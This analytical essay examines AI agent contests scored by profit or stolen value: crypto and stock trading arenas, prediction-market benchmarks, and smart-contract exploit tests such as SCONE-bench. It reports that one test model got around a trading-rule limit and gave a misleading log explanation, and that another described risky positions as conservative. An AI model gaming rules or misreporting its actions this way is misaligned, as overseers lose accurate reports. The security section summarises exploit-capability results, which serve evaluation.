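| XRP | $12,654 | $633 | $633 |
| Total | $91,219 | $4,561 | $3,845 |

Without stops, Claude would have lost 37% of the account, far more than it had gained, and the price of ether would have been within 0.4% of the level at which the exchange forcibly closes the position. With stops, the loss would still have been 31%. The stops on bitcoin and ether were about 4% below the current price, so most of the loss would have happened before they triggered. The stop on XRP was almost 11% below and wouldn't have triggered.

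Stop orders matter more in a larger fall. If all three of Claude's filled at their set prices, the account could lose no more than about $4,570, or 37%, however far prices dropped. In a crash, though, prices can fall past a stop before anyone buys. The XRP stop may also have existed only in Claude's plan. The account record gives order numbers for the bitcoin and ether stops, but for XRP it has −1, a common placeholder for a missing value.

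In its reasoning at the time, Claude described its three positions as "reinforcing a conservative trading approach". An owner who read this without checking the size of the positions would have badly misjudged the risk.

The 5% fall didn't come before Bitcoin reached Claude's target, and the position closed at a profit. A week later the account was still worth around $12,000, according to Aigazine, but it ended the season at $6,919, 44% below its value on 20 October.

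Stops couldn't prevent this because they limit the loss on one trade, not on a series of trades. Claude estimated that it was risking $997 on the bitcoin trade, about 10% of the account at the time. An agent that loses 10% seven times in a row has lost more than half its money. Protos reports that all six models made money on only 25% to 30% of their trades. If an agent makes 38 trades, as Claude did, and has an independent 27.5% chance of winning each one, it has a 73% chance of losing seven in a row at some point. Claude's wins were too small to make up for its losses.

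### What the logs revealed

Under identical instructions, the models traded very differently. Gemini made 238 trades and Qwen only 43, but Qwen paid more in fees, $1,654 compared with Gemini's $1,331, by Protos' figures. That is about $38 per trade for Qwen and $6 for Gemini. Fees depend on position size, and Nof1 had noticed that Qwen consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's. If Qwen won no more than 30% of its trades, its whole profit came from at most about a dozen of them.

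So the winner was the agent that bet the most, as the theory would predict for many such contests. But this is only one contest, and the losers fit the theory less well. Big bets should produce the worst results as well as the best, yet GPT-5 and Gemini lost the most money with much smaller positions.

Qwen also reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest. Nof1 had seen the same difference across several runs and judged that it had no apparent connection with performance, although Qwen finished first in the final table and GPT-5 last.

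In Nof1's early trials, agents traded so often and for such small gains that fees dominated their results. Nof1 responded by asking for exit plans, encouraging fewer and larger positions, introducing leverage, and telling the models to base the size of each position on their stated confidence. Nof1 therefore built some of the risk into the contest, and a model that overstated its confidence would tend to bet too much. Nof1 allowed leverage because the exchange was built for it, and because it speeds up results and tests a model's discipline. These are fair reasons for an experiment, but as Sina points out, the design leaves no way to separate the models' own tendency to take risks from the effect of the prompt.

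The logs also contained mistakes that an owner would want to know about even if they lost no money. Agents read price data in the wrong order, which Nof1 fixed before the season, and some became indecisive when the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing. GPT-5 wrote an exit condition and later expressed uncertainty about how to apply it. In trial runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned its exit plans early more often than the other models. Claude kept to its plan for the bitcoin trade through 443 consecutive evaluations but still lost 31% over the season.

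When Gemini 2.5 Flash, a test model that didn't compete, got around the limit of three consecutive holds, the one-line explanation it wrote for the log made this look like an ordinary trading decision. Nof1 could recognise the trick because that version of its software also recorded the model's internal reasoning. Nof1 describes a single case in an experimental version of the contest, so it is impossible to say how common this behaviour is.

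### Season 1.5

Nof1's next contest, which it called Season 1.5, was better designed. From 20 November to 3 December 2025, eight models traded contracts linked to American technology stocks. Each model ran four accounts of $10,000 with different prompts. Lu, in *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, describes the four modes:

- New Baseline was an improved version of the original set-up, with news and other new data.
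- Monk Mode told models to preserve their capital and trade less.
- Situational Awareness showed models the current standings and gave them the goal of finishing first.
- Max Leverage forced models to use 20-fold leverage on the Nasdaq index and 10-fold leverage on everything else.

The 32 accounts lost about a third of their money overall, and only six made a profit, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 won with a reported gain of 12.11% across the four modes. Aigazine gives its returns as 34.59% in Situational Awareness and 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48% in the others, which means about 85% of its profit came from one account. These four returns average 10.2%, so the 12.11% figure probably comes from a different date. A profit under four different prompts is better evidence of consistency than anything in the first season, but all four accounts traded the same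 stocks during the same two weeks, and three of the gains were small enough to be noise.

The Situational Awareness mode comes close to the experiment suggested in the discussion of incentives, in which the same agent runs with and without the standings. Grok's return was much higher with the standings, and it may have gambled to win, but the prompt changed the goal as well as the information, and each model ran only once in each mode. Grok also made only 158 trades in this mode, compared with 1,418 for Qwen, and Sina notes that nobody can tell whether Grok was reacting to its rivals or to the market. Comparing all eight models' position sizes with and without the standings would be more informative than comparing their returns.

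The comparison between New Baseline and Monk Mode is clearer. The figures below are approximate because Lu's student science-fair paper contains some inconsistent numbers. The figures also leave out Grok 4, the eighth model.

| Model | Profit or loss, New Baseline | Profit or loss, Monk Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +$48 | +$366 |
| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 | −$1,252 |
| Qwen3-Max | −$4,137 | −$679 |
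| DeepSeek v3.1 | −$5,053 | +$730 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 | −$1,915 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −$5,765 | −$1,045 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 | −$1,094 |

All seven models did better in Monk Mode, and the average loss fell from about $4,100 to $700. Lower fees account for only about $570 of the improvement. Average leverage hardly changed, so the agents may have spent more time out of the market. Agents that lose money by trading will lose less if they trade less, even if their judgement is no better.

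The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek rising from fourth to first and GPT-5.1 falling from second to sixth. A developer who wanted the best model for a cautious client would have learned little from the New Baseline results. A cautious prompt reduced losses for every model tested, which is a more useful finding for that client.

### Contests in other markets

In April 2026, HKU Business School in Hong Kong began a contest called Agentic Trader. Ten models each received $100,000 and the same tools and leverage settings, and traded currencies, precious metals and the S&P index at live prices. The school's announcement, *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), doesn't specify whether the money was real. After six weeks, Qwen3.5 Plus had gained 9.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 had lost 15.1%.

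HKU Business School concludes from this contest that taking more risk did not necessarily improve results. DeepSeek and Gemini 3.1 Pro used relatively high leverage and had larger drawdowns, and DeepSeek came last. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and roughly broke even. It is less clear which model did best, because the school's announcement names Qwen as the most profitable but elsewhere credits Kimi K2.5 with the strongest return and careful risk management. Kimi may have had the best return relative to the risk it took. The school also warns that six weeks of results are weak evidence of long-term ability.

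A model's result also depends on the software around it. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Agents Trade* by combining five models with four agent designs in Agent Market Arena, which uses live prices but simulated money. One design, InvestorAgent, is a single agent with a memory, while another, HedgeFundAgent, combines the opinions of sixteen specialised agents. Each combination decided once a day whether to buy, sell or hold each of four assets: Tesla, BioMarin (a drug company), bitcoin and ether. After two months, Qian and colleagues concluded that the design of the agent affected results more than the choice of model.

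The data support this less firmly than Qian and colleagues suggest. HedgeFundAgent's returns on all four assets were identical to two decimal places whichever of the five models it used, including −29.15% on Tesla and +39.66% on ether. Qian and colleagues attribute this stability to the way HedgeFundAgent coordinates its specialists. But five different models would be very unlikely to produce the same returns unless the model had almost no influence on the decisions or the software had a fault. In other designs, the model mattered a great deal. TradeAgent lost 38.72% on Tesla with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.91% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

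One rough check is to leave out HedgeFundAgent and compare average returns for the other three designs with average returns for the five models.

| Asset | Gap between best and worst design | Gap between best and worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 31.6 points | 17.7 points |
| BioMarin | 9.4 points | 10.8 points |
| Bitcoin | 5.4 points | 10.0 points |
| Ether | 12.0 points | 6.5 points |

Design mattered more than the model for two assets and less for the other two. Each combination ran only once, so chance could explain some of these differences. Still, the experiment shows that a model's return with one design is a poor guide to its return with another. A ranking like Alpha Arena's, where every model uses the same software, is therefore weak evidence of how those models would perform in an owner's own system.

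Qian and colleagues also write that AI agents consistently beat simply buying and holding. But no agent did so on Tesla, where the stock gained 46.88% and the best agent gained 40.83%.

### Whether winners kept winning

If rankings measured lasting skill, roughly the same models should come out on top each time. The table below shows the results of three model families in three contests. The Season 1.5 figures come from balances that Aigazine reported shortly after the official close.

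| Family | Alpha Arena Season 1 (crypto) | Season 1.5 (stocks) | Agentic Trader (mainly currencies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +22.3% (Qwen3-Max) | −40.5% (Qwen3-Max) | +9.9% (Qwen3.5 Plus) |
| DeepSeek | +4.9% (v3.1) | −40.6% (v3.1) | −15.1% (V3.2) |
| GPT | −62.7% (GPT-5) | −10.9% (GPT-5.1) | About 0% (GPT-5.4) |

The same versions of Qwen and DeepSeek that led the first season lost about 40% in the next one, less than three weeks later. GPT went from last place to second, though with a newer model. The markets and prompts had also changed, so Qwen might have some skill specific to cryptocurrency, but nobody has repeated the first season to test this.

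News stories that cover only the winners of trading contests can make AI agents seem more profitable than they typically are. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 contests. Every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two, ThinkAdvisor reports.

Some of the evidence also disappears between contests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the most in Season 1, by Protos' figures, and newer versions replaced them in Season 1.5. The change was probably routine, but it ended the two worst records after Season 1. Grok 4.20 entered Season 1.5 as an unnamed "Mystery Model", according to Aigazine. An anonymous entry could let a developer claim the model if it won and stay silent if it lost, although there is no sign that Grok's developer planned to do so.

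Nof1 held several trial runs before the first season and found that the rankings varied from one run to another. It revised the prompt many times and kept the features that improved performance, but it published only general patterns from these trials. Without the trial results, outsiders can't work out how much of the final ranking was due to chance.

Old standings can stay online after they are out of date. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* describes DeepSeek as leading the first season with a gain of 46%, and GPT-5 as down 75%. Both figures come from partway through the contest, which ended with DeepSeek up 4.9% and GPT-5 down 63%.

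Whole contests can also disappear. ThinkAdvisor notes that they tend to be short, perhaps because most agents lose money, and that startups often set them up to promote other products. Nof1 itself is building a system for private investors who want to create trading agents. But selection might also make public contests understate what the best private agents can do. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects that anyone whose AI agent finds a profitable strategy will keep it secret.

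In May 2026, Azhang thought that language models couldn't make money without a great deal of supporting software. By late November 2026, Nof1 hadn't begun Season 2. It plans to run a longer contest and include simple strategies, such as buying and holding, for comparison, according to Sina. The new season will focus on a model that Nof1 is developing, so it may not show whether Qwen or Grok 4.20 could have repeated their wins.

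## Prediction-market contests and the gap between accuracy and profit

Every contract on a prediction market resolves to yes or no, so an evaluator can measure both an agent's forecasting accuracy and its profit. Cryptocurrency contests lack such a check on accuracy because nobody can say afterward what the right price was. Accuracy and profit often don't match, so a contest that ranks agents by profit can put a worse forecaster above a better one.

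### How a forecast becomes a bet

A yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who buys one at 60 cents gains 40 cents or loses 60. If the event has a true probability p* and the contract costs q, the buyer makes p* − q on average. A buyer at 60 cents therefore breaks even on average when the event has a 60% chance, which is why traders read the price as the market's estimate of the probability. A matching no contract costs about 40 cents and pays $1 if the event doesn't happen.

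An agent that puts an event's chance at 70% expects to make 10 cents on each 60-cent contract, before trading costs. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, charges 7% × price × (1 − price) on orders that fill immediately, according to the trading agent's instructions in *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026). That is about 1.7 cents on this contract. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the gap between the buying and selling prices is often another 2 to 5 cents. The agent must also decide how many contracts to buy and whether to sell before the event.

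Market prices can be hard to beat. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared prices from the month before the 2024 American presidential election with three poll-based models. They used the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that averages the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. In the national race, Kalshi and three other markets without tight limits on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while the models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. But the national race was a single event, and the markets happened to favour the winner. In 24 House districts with little trading, one of the models beat Kalshi, which suggests that thinly traded markets are easier to beat.

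### Prediction Arena

Prediction Arena gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each agent received current prices, the state of its account and a summary of its recent wins and losses. It could search the web, keep notes and trade in a fixed list of 29 market series. Its instructions were to maximise profit. It could not borrow money or spend more than 15% of its account on one market.

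From 9 February, the same models also traded with real money on Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, where they could search the whole exchange for opportunities. Four newer models joined for the last three days, trading with simulated money.

All six original models lost money on Kalshi, with losses ranging from 16.0% for Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in skill and discipline, not luck. If they are right, the models that did well early should have kept doing well.

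The paper splits the contest into two phases, the first ending on 14 February, and gives each model's first-phase return and final balance. Grok 4.20, for instance, lost 4.4% in the first phase, which left $9,560. It finished with $7,999, so it lost 16.3% in the second. The third column below shows second-phase returns calculated this way, which do not appear in the paper.

| Model | First phase | Second phase (calculated) | Whole contest | Trades, whole contest |
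|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% | 361 |
| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% | 424 |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% | 452 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% | 886 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% | 664 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% | 129 |

The order nearly reversed between the two phases, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 (1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones). Zhang and colleagues list this correlation among their planned measures but give no figure. They instead compare the first phase with the final standings and describe a partial reordering. That comparison gives a correlation of about +0.8, but the final standings include the first phase, so some agreement is expected.

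Six models are too few to establish that early leaders tend to do badly later. If the first phase had no bearing on the second, a correlation this strong in either direction would still occur about 7% of the time. The models also bet on many of the same events, so they aren't six independent tests. The organisers chose the dividing date after seeing the data, although a split at Grok 4.20's peak on 6 February, when it was up 15.5%, would have made its reversal even larger. The negative correlation is still some evidence against the idea that the table measured a stable trait, because a stable trait should have produced a positive correlation.

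The reversal may simply reflect how much each model traded. Zhang and colleagues mention that the decision whether to keep trading at all affected results in the second phase. Grok 4.1 Fast made only 129 trades on Kalshi in 57 days and none on Polymarket, so it may have lost little in the second phase because it had almost stopped trading. The paper gives trade counts only for the whole contest, so readers can't check how active each model was in each phase.

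In a 23-day run before the contest, Grok 4.20 gained 10.9% with a maximum drawdown of 4.1%. Someone who chose it because of that run would then have lost 20% in eight weeks. The paper describes the 23-day run as the only profitable real-money run on Kalshi in any of its evaluation periods, but it gives no details of other runs from before the contest.

### Winning by not trading

Of the six models given real money to trade on Polymarket, Grok 4.1 Fast had the best return, 0%, because it made no trades. The other five lost between 0.09% and 2.68%. On Kalshi, an agent that kept its $10,000 in cash would have finished about $1,600 ahead of GLM-4.7.

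Declining to trade can be good judgement, especially when costs make the average trade unprofitable. It can also result from excessive caution or a software fault, and a 0% return doesn't show which was the reason. Zhang and colleagues treat such cases inconsistently. They leave Gemini 3.1 Pro out of their Kalshi comparison because it made no trades, but they include Grok 4.1 Fast's 0% return in their Polymarket average.

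The paper contrasts that average, a loss of 1.1%, with a loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same month, and concludes that the design of the platform matters a great deal. The 22.6% is hard to reconcile with the balances in the table, which imply an average loss of about 11% from 15 February to the end. Even with the lower figure, the gap between the platforms is large, but it may exist because the models risked less money on Polymarket, not because they chose better bets there. Grok 4.20 made only 18 trades on Polymarket, compared with 424 over the longer Kalshi contest.

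A similar problem appears in PredictionMarketBench, which replays historical Kalshi data so that different agents can trade in the same markets. Arora and Malpani gave each agent $1,000 for each of four events. An agent that occasionally placed small random orders lost 0.13% overall, while one using GPT-4.1 nano, a small and now old model, lost 2.77%. But the random agent ranked higher because it traded less. It traded 83 contracts and lost about 6.2 cents per contract, while the GPT-4.1 nano agent traded 2,077 and lost about 5.3 cents per contract.

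### Whether profit can be gamed

An objective outcome doesn't make a contest's score a good measure of forecasting. Zhang and colleagues write that real markets provide "objective ground truth that cannot be gamed or overfitted", which is partly right. As in live trading, agents can't rely on memorised answers, and accounts this small can't influence the weather or, in most cases, the price.

The 83-cent strategy, for instance, can be adapted to fit the 15% cap. An agent with no forecasting skill divides its account equally among seven unrelated contracts, each fairly priced at 97 cents. Before fees, it has an 81% chance of winning all seven and gaining 3.1%. If one contract fails, it loses 11.6%, which would still have put it first in the Kalshi table. Its chance of beating GLM-4.7 is therefore about 98%. The paper notes that buying a contract at 99 cents reveals almost nothing about an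 agent's ability, but the profit still counts toward the account balance.

Win rates have a related weakness, because they ignore the price paid for each position. On Polymarket, GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% of its settled positions and lost 0.09% of its money, while Grok 4.20 won 71.4% and lost 1.85%. In the second phase of the Kalshi contest, the models with the highest win rates over the whole contest tended to have the worst returns, with a rank correlation that is also about −0.8, although Zhang and colleagues call the win rate on settled positions the strongest predictor of performance across the contest.

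The score also depended heavily on weather markets, which accounted for between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions on Kalshi. An agent with a good source of temperature forecasts could have done well without being able to forecast anything else.

The organisers sensibly capped positions because an agent without a limit might bet everything on one contract, go bankrupt and leave them with nothing more to observe. They wanted to see performance over time, not one lucky bet. They also recognised that the cap limits how much an agent can stake on an accurate forecast. If an agent correctly gives a 90% chance to an event priced at 60 cents, the Kelly rule would stake 75% of the account, but the cap allows only 15%.

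The cap also hides recklessness, because an agent that tried to stake its whole account would make the same trade, and the same profit, as one that tried to stake 15%. A record of the orders that the software blocked would show the difference. Even with the cap, related positions could lose money together, as they did on 11 February, when Grok 4.20's account fell by 9% in a little over five hours.

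### Why a worse forecaster can earn more

Gu and colleagues give an example in which an event has a true probability of 60%, the market prices it at 50%, and a forecaster puts it at 90%. The market is more accurate, since it is off by 10 percentage points and the forecaster by 30. But the forecaster buys yes contracts at 50 cents that are worth 60 cents on average, and so makes an average of 10 cents on each. A bet on a single event makes money on average when the forecast is on the same side of the market price as the true probability, even if the forecast is less accurate than the price.

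To connect accuracy with profit, Gu and colleagues propose a rule for the size of the bet. Under the Brier score, a forecaster with probability p should buy 2(p − q) contracts at price q, or bet the other way if the result is negative. The bet grows with the disagreement. Once the outcome o is known (1 for yes, 0 for no), the profit before trading costs is 2(p − q)(o − q), and a little algebra splits it in two:

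2(p − q)(o − q) = [(q − o)² − (p − o)²] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the score gap, which is positive when the forecast was more accurate than the price. The last part is the divergence, which measures how far the forecast was from the price and is never negative. The forecaster in the example buys 0.8 contracts and expects to make 8 cents. The expected score gap is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, because the market is more accurate, but the divergence is 0.16, which more than makes up for it. (The paper's version of the Brier score counts the error on both yes and no, which doubles all of these figures.)

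A perfect forecaster following the same rule would put the chance at 60%, buy 0.2 contracts and expect to make 2 cents. The overconfident forecaster bets four times as much, so it earns four times as much on average. A profit table would usually rank the overconfident forecaster higher, although its average profit per dollar staked is the same. If both followed the Kelly rule instead, the overconfident one would stake 80% of its account on every such bet, and its typical balance would shrink by about a quarter each time.

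The general result covers any proper scoring rule and any number of outcomes. If S(p) is the forecaster's expected score, with higher being better, and S(q) is the market's, then

expected profit = S(p) − S(q) + D(q, p) − L.

A large order pushes up the price as it fills, and the resulting extra cost is called the liquidity loss. If the divergence associated with the chosen scoring rule is at least as large as this loss, a forecaster who beats the market on accuracy is sure to have a positive expected profit. Gu and colleagues prove that their betting rule is essentially the only one with this guarantee. Some older prediction markets set prices by a formula that makes the divergence and the liquidity loss cancel exactly, so profit equals the gap between the forecaster's and the market's accuracy scores. The major exchanges now match buyers with sellers instead, so profit can differ from that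 gap.

The rule matters most when an event has three or more possible outcomes. In another of the paper's examples, a forecaster gives three outcomes chances of 61%, 39% and 0%. The market prices them at 10, 89 and 1 cents, and the true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. The forecaster and the market are both badly wrong, but the forecaster is closer to the truth. If it bets only on the outcome where it disagrees most with the market, it pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5 cents on average. Under the proposed rule, it also bets heavily against the second outcome, which the market overprices by 79 cents, and makes 72 cents overall on average.

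Gu and colleagues applied their rule to an archive of 94,453 forecasts by 18 models, assuming the bets would not move prices. The table shows five of the stronger forecasters and gives each figure as a percentage of the money staked. The letters mark different prompts for the same model.

| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
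| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3 |

GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market but made money under both prompts, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. Most of the 18 models lost money, so the ones in the table are not typical.

A live test on Kalshi is encouraging but much too small to be conclusive. An agent based on Gemini 3 started with $200 and gained 80% in 26 days. Without its three best and three worst trades, it would have gained 24%. The divergence depends only on the forecast and the price, which are fixed before the outcome is known, so any luck must show up in the score gap, which accounted for about 90% of the profit. The agent also paid $26 in fees, or 13% of its starting money.

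### Contests scored on accuracy

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues for scoring forecasts directly, because profit mixes accuracy with bet size, timing and appetite for risk. A proper scoring rule removes the last three, so an agent can't raise its expected score by betting more. Some bad incentives remain, since forecasters who care only about first place may still exaggerate.

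Prophet Arena measures both accuracy and profit. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models the same news and market prices for 1,367 events, mostly in sport, and asked for probabilities. They then calculated what each model would have earned by staking $1 on every market, on whichever side its forecast favoured, so no model could win by declining to bet.

GPT-5 had the best Brier score of the five models that the paper highlights, at 0.184, slightly better than the market's 0.187. Betting on its forecasts would still have returned only 94.3 cents per dollar staked. The accuracy gap is well within the margin of error, so GPT-5's forecasts may have contained no information that wasn't already in the market price. Flat stakes can also lower returns, because they put as much money on small disagreements with the market as on large ones. The models' ranking also depended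 on the measure, with Grok 4 second of the five on accuracy but fourth on returns.

Brier scores are also hard to interpret without a reference point. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), models received only the text of each question. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183, almost the same as GPT-5 in Prophet Arena, but the similarity means little because the questions were different. Opus scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport. Forecasting the average frequency of yes on every question would have scored 0.216 overall.

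*Foresight Arena* (2026) measures how much an agent improves on the market price. It predicts that the improvement will be small in heavily traded markets, at around 0.01 to 0.03. By a rough calculation, a perfectly accurate forecaster facing prices near 50 cents would need about 130 independent questions for an improvement of 0.03 to reach a t-statistic of 2, and about 400 for an improvement of 0.01. Prediction Arena produced 700 settled positions, but they were spread over six models and many depended on the same weather.

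The forecasting platform Metaculus has the longest record of AI forecasters competing against human professionals, and anyone can enter a bot in its tournaments. Metaculus reports that 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions in the spring 2026 round. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of ten leading bots against a team of professionals, where zero would be a tie.

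| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The professionals came out ahead in all six seasons, a much steadier pattern than any in the profit rankings, although their latest lead is far too small to distinguish from chance. Only the best bots came that close; a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.1. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

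Results elsewhere are similar but more disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and that the forecasters had worked largely alone. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the age of the human forecasts is a real weakness in the comparison.

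Accuracy contests also provide a check on claims about profit. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports that the founder of Preseen, a forecasting company, told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Founders whose AI lost money have less reason to mention it. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the company also came third in Metaculus' spring 2026 cup, but warns that such results are closer to exhibitions than to rigorous head-to-head tests. Even so, a public ranking against other forecasters on the same questions is easier to assess than a founder's account of private profits.

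An accurate forecaster can still lose money by betting badly. In a preliminary test, *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster fixed and found that rules for choosing bets, setting their size and controlling risk materially affected results. In the archive that Gu and colleagues used, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same edge over the market in accuracy, and under the proposed betting rule they earned similar returns, 29.0% and 26.7%. The paper's reported differences between that rule and the Kelly rule imply that Kelly betting would have lost all of the money bet on Claude's forecasts and gained about 1,250% on GPT-5.6 Sol's.

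## Security tests scored by payout or stolen value

Many companies pay outsiders rewards, called bug bounties, for reporting security flaws in their software. BountyBench, a test released in 2025, uses 40 flaws for which companies had offered between $10 and $30,485, so an evaluator can add up the rewards an agent would have earned. Other tests measure how much money an attacker could steal, which is closer to the harm a flaw can do. The two figures can differ greatly because companies choose how much to offer, and that amount need not match what a thief could take.

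An agent that makes a mistake in a trading contest loses money from its own account, but in most security tests it loses nothing. Outside the test, a security agent's mistake may place a heavy burden on someone else, such as the person who has to read a false report.

### Stolen money on SCONE-bench

Real attackers had already stolen from all 405 smart contracts in SCONE-bench. For each attempt, the agent gets the contract's code and a million units of the currency used on its copy of the blockchain. It succeeds if its attack script leaves it at least 0.1 units richer. Xiao and colleagues convert the gain to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

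Ten models each had eight attempts at every contract. Together, they robbed 207 contracts, or 51%, and took $550.1 million in simulated money. A contract counted if any attempt by any model succeeded, so the 51% reflects up to 80 attempts per contract. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the models would still have robbed about 55% of the contracts. Real attempts aren't independent, since some contracts are hard for every model, but the combined total is a poor measure of how often any one agent succeeds.

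Xiao and colleagues describe the $550.1 million as revenue and say they can't calculate the profit, because they chose contracts they already knew were vulnerable. A real thief would have to find those contracts and pay for the searches that turned up nothing.

To estimate profit, they also searched for flaws nobody had reported. They started with 9.4 million contracts that appeared on one blockchain between April and October 2025. They kept the 2,849 that met several conditions, including recent trading, public code and at least $1,000 available to trade against. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 then made one attempt at each.

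| | SCONE-bench | Search of recent contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 405, all with known flaws | 2,849, none with known flaws |
| Attempts per contract | 8 by each of ten models | 1 by each of two models |
| Contracts robbed | 207 | 2 |
| Simulated revenue | $550.1 million | $3,694 |
| Cost of running the model | Not part of the score | $3,476 (GPT-5) |
| Profit | Unknown | $218 (GPT-5) |

The $218 profit is 6% of the revenue and excludes the cost of the researchers' time. It also depended on luck and timing. One flaw was worth about $2,500 on the day of the search but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June. Four days after the agent found the other flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. Neither flaw alone would have covered GPT-5's costs. If such flaws turn up at random and average two per search, about 40% of searches would find one or none and probably lose money.

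A search like this may now be clearly profitable. Xiao and colleagues expected costs to fall quickly, partly because attackers could screen out more of the unpromising contracts. The amount of text Claude models needed to produce a successful attack also fell by roughly two-thirds over four generations.

The choice of contracts affects the apparent return even more in *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that an agent using GPT-5.5 stole $57.4 million in simulation across 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case. That is about $120,000 for every dollar spent on the model, compared with $1.06 for GPT-5 in the search of recent contracts. GPT-5.5 is the stronger model, but the main difference is that real attackers had already robbed all the contracts it was tested on.

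### How a few contracts decide the total

Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of 34 contracts that had been robbed after the models' training data ended, taking up to $4.6 million. Two of those 19 contracts accounted for 92% of the money, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000.

Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the largest contract, labeled FPC in the benchmark. An agent that matched Opus on FPC and failed on every other contract would finish with about three times as much money as an agent that succeeded on only the other 18. FPC accounted for about 95% of the $3.7 million Opus took from 13 contracts.

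A larger theft doesn't necessarily require more skill. Xiao and colleagues studied 48 contracts robbed since the start of 2025 and found almost no correlation between the amount stolen and several measures of code complexity. They concluded that revenue depends mainly on how much money a contract holds.

The argument for scoring attacks by total stolen value rather than success rate is that attackers care about money, even though a few outliers dominate the total. The success rate also treats any two successful attacks as equal. On FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took three times as much, because Opus looked more thoroughly for everything the flaw put at risk. This is a good argument for counting dollars to estimate harm. It is a weaker argument for ranking agents by ability that way, and it has little to do with whether either agent would succeed again.

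Newer models have stolen far larger totals, but those totals still depend on a handful of contracts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results for 12 thefts from 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lead largely to Mythos Preview being the only model to rob all 12 contracts. Every other model failed on the same contract, and all but one of them failed on a second. Comparing the $35 million with the earlier $4.6 million would be misleading because the contracts were different.

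Tests that don't count money show rapid progress too. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Google's V8 browser software into working attacks. In May, Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of 41 flaws, while no other model reached it on any of them with the standard software. By September, OpenAI's newest model had scored 100%, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026).

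### What best-of-eight hides

SCONE-bench scores an agent on the best of eight attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, and the chance that all eight succeed is p⁸.

| Chance of success per attempt | Best-of-eight | All-of-eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.0% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 43.0% |
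| 99% | Almost 100% | 92.3% |

An agent that fails half the time and one that fails once in a hundred attempts score almost the same when only the best of eight attempts counts, but they score 0.4% and 92.3% when all eight must succeed.

Best-of-eight is a reasonable way to measure some threats. A thief can rehearse on a private copy of a blockchain, throw away seven failed scripts and use the eighth. But Cheng and colleagues point out that other attackers may get only one attempt, so buyers of attack software care about stability.

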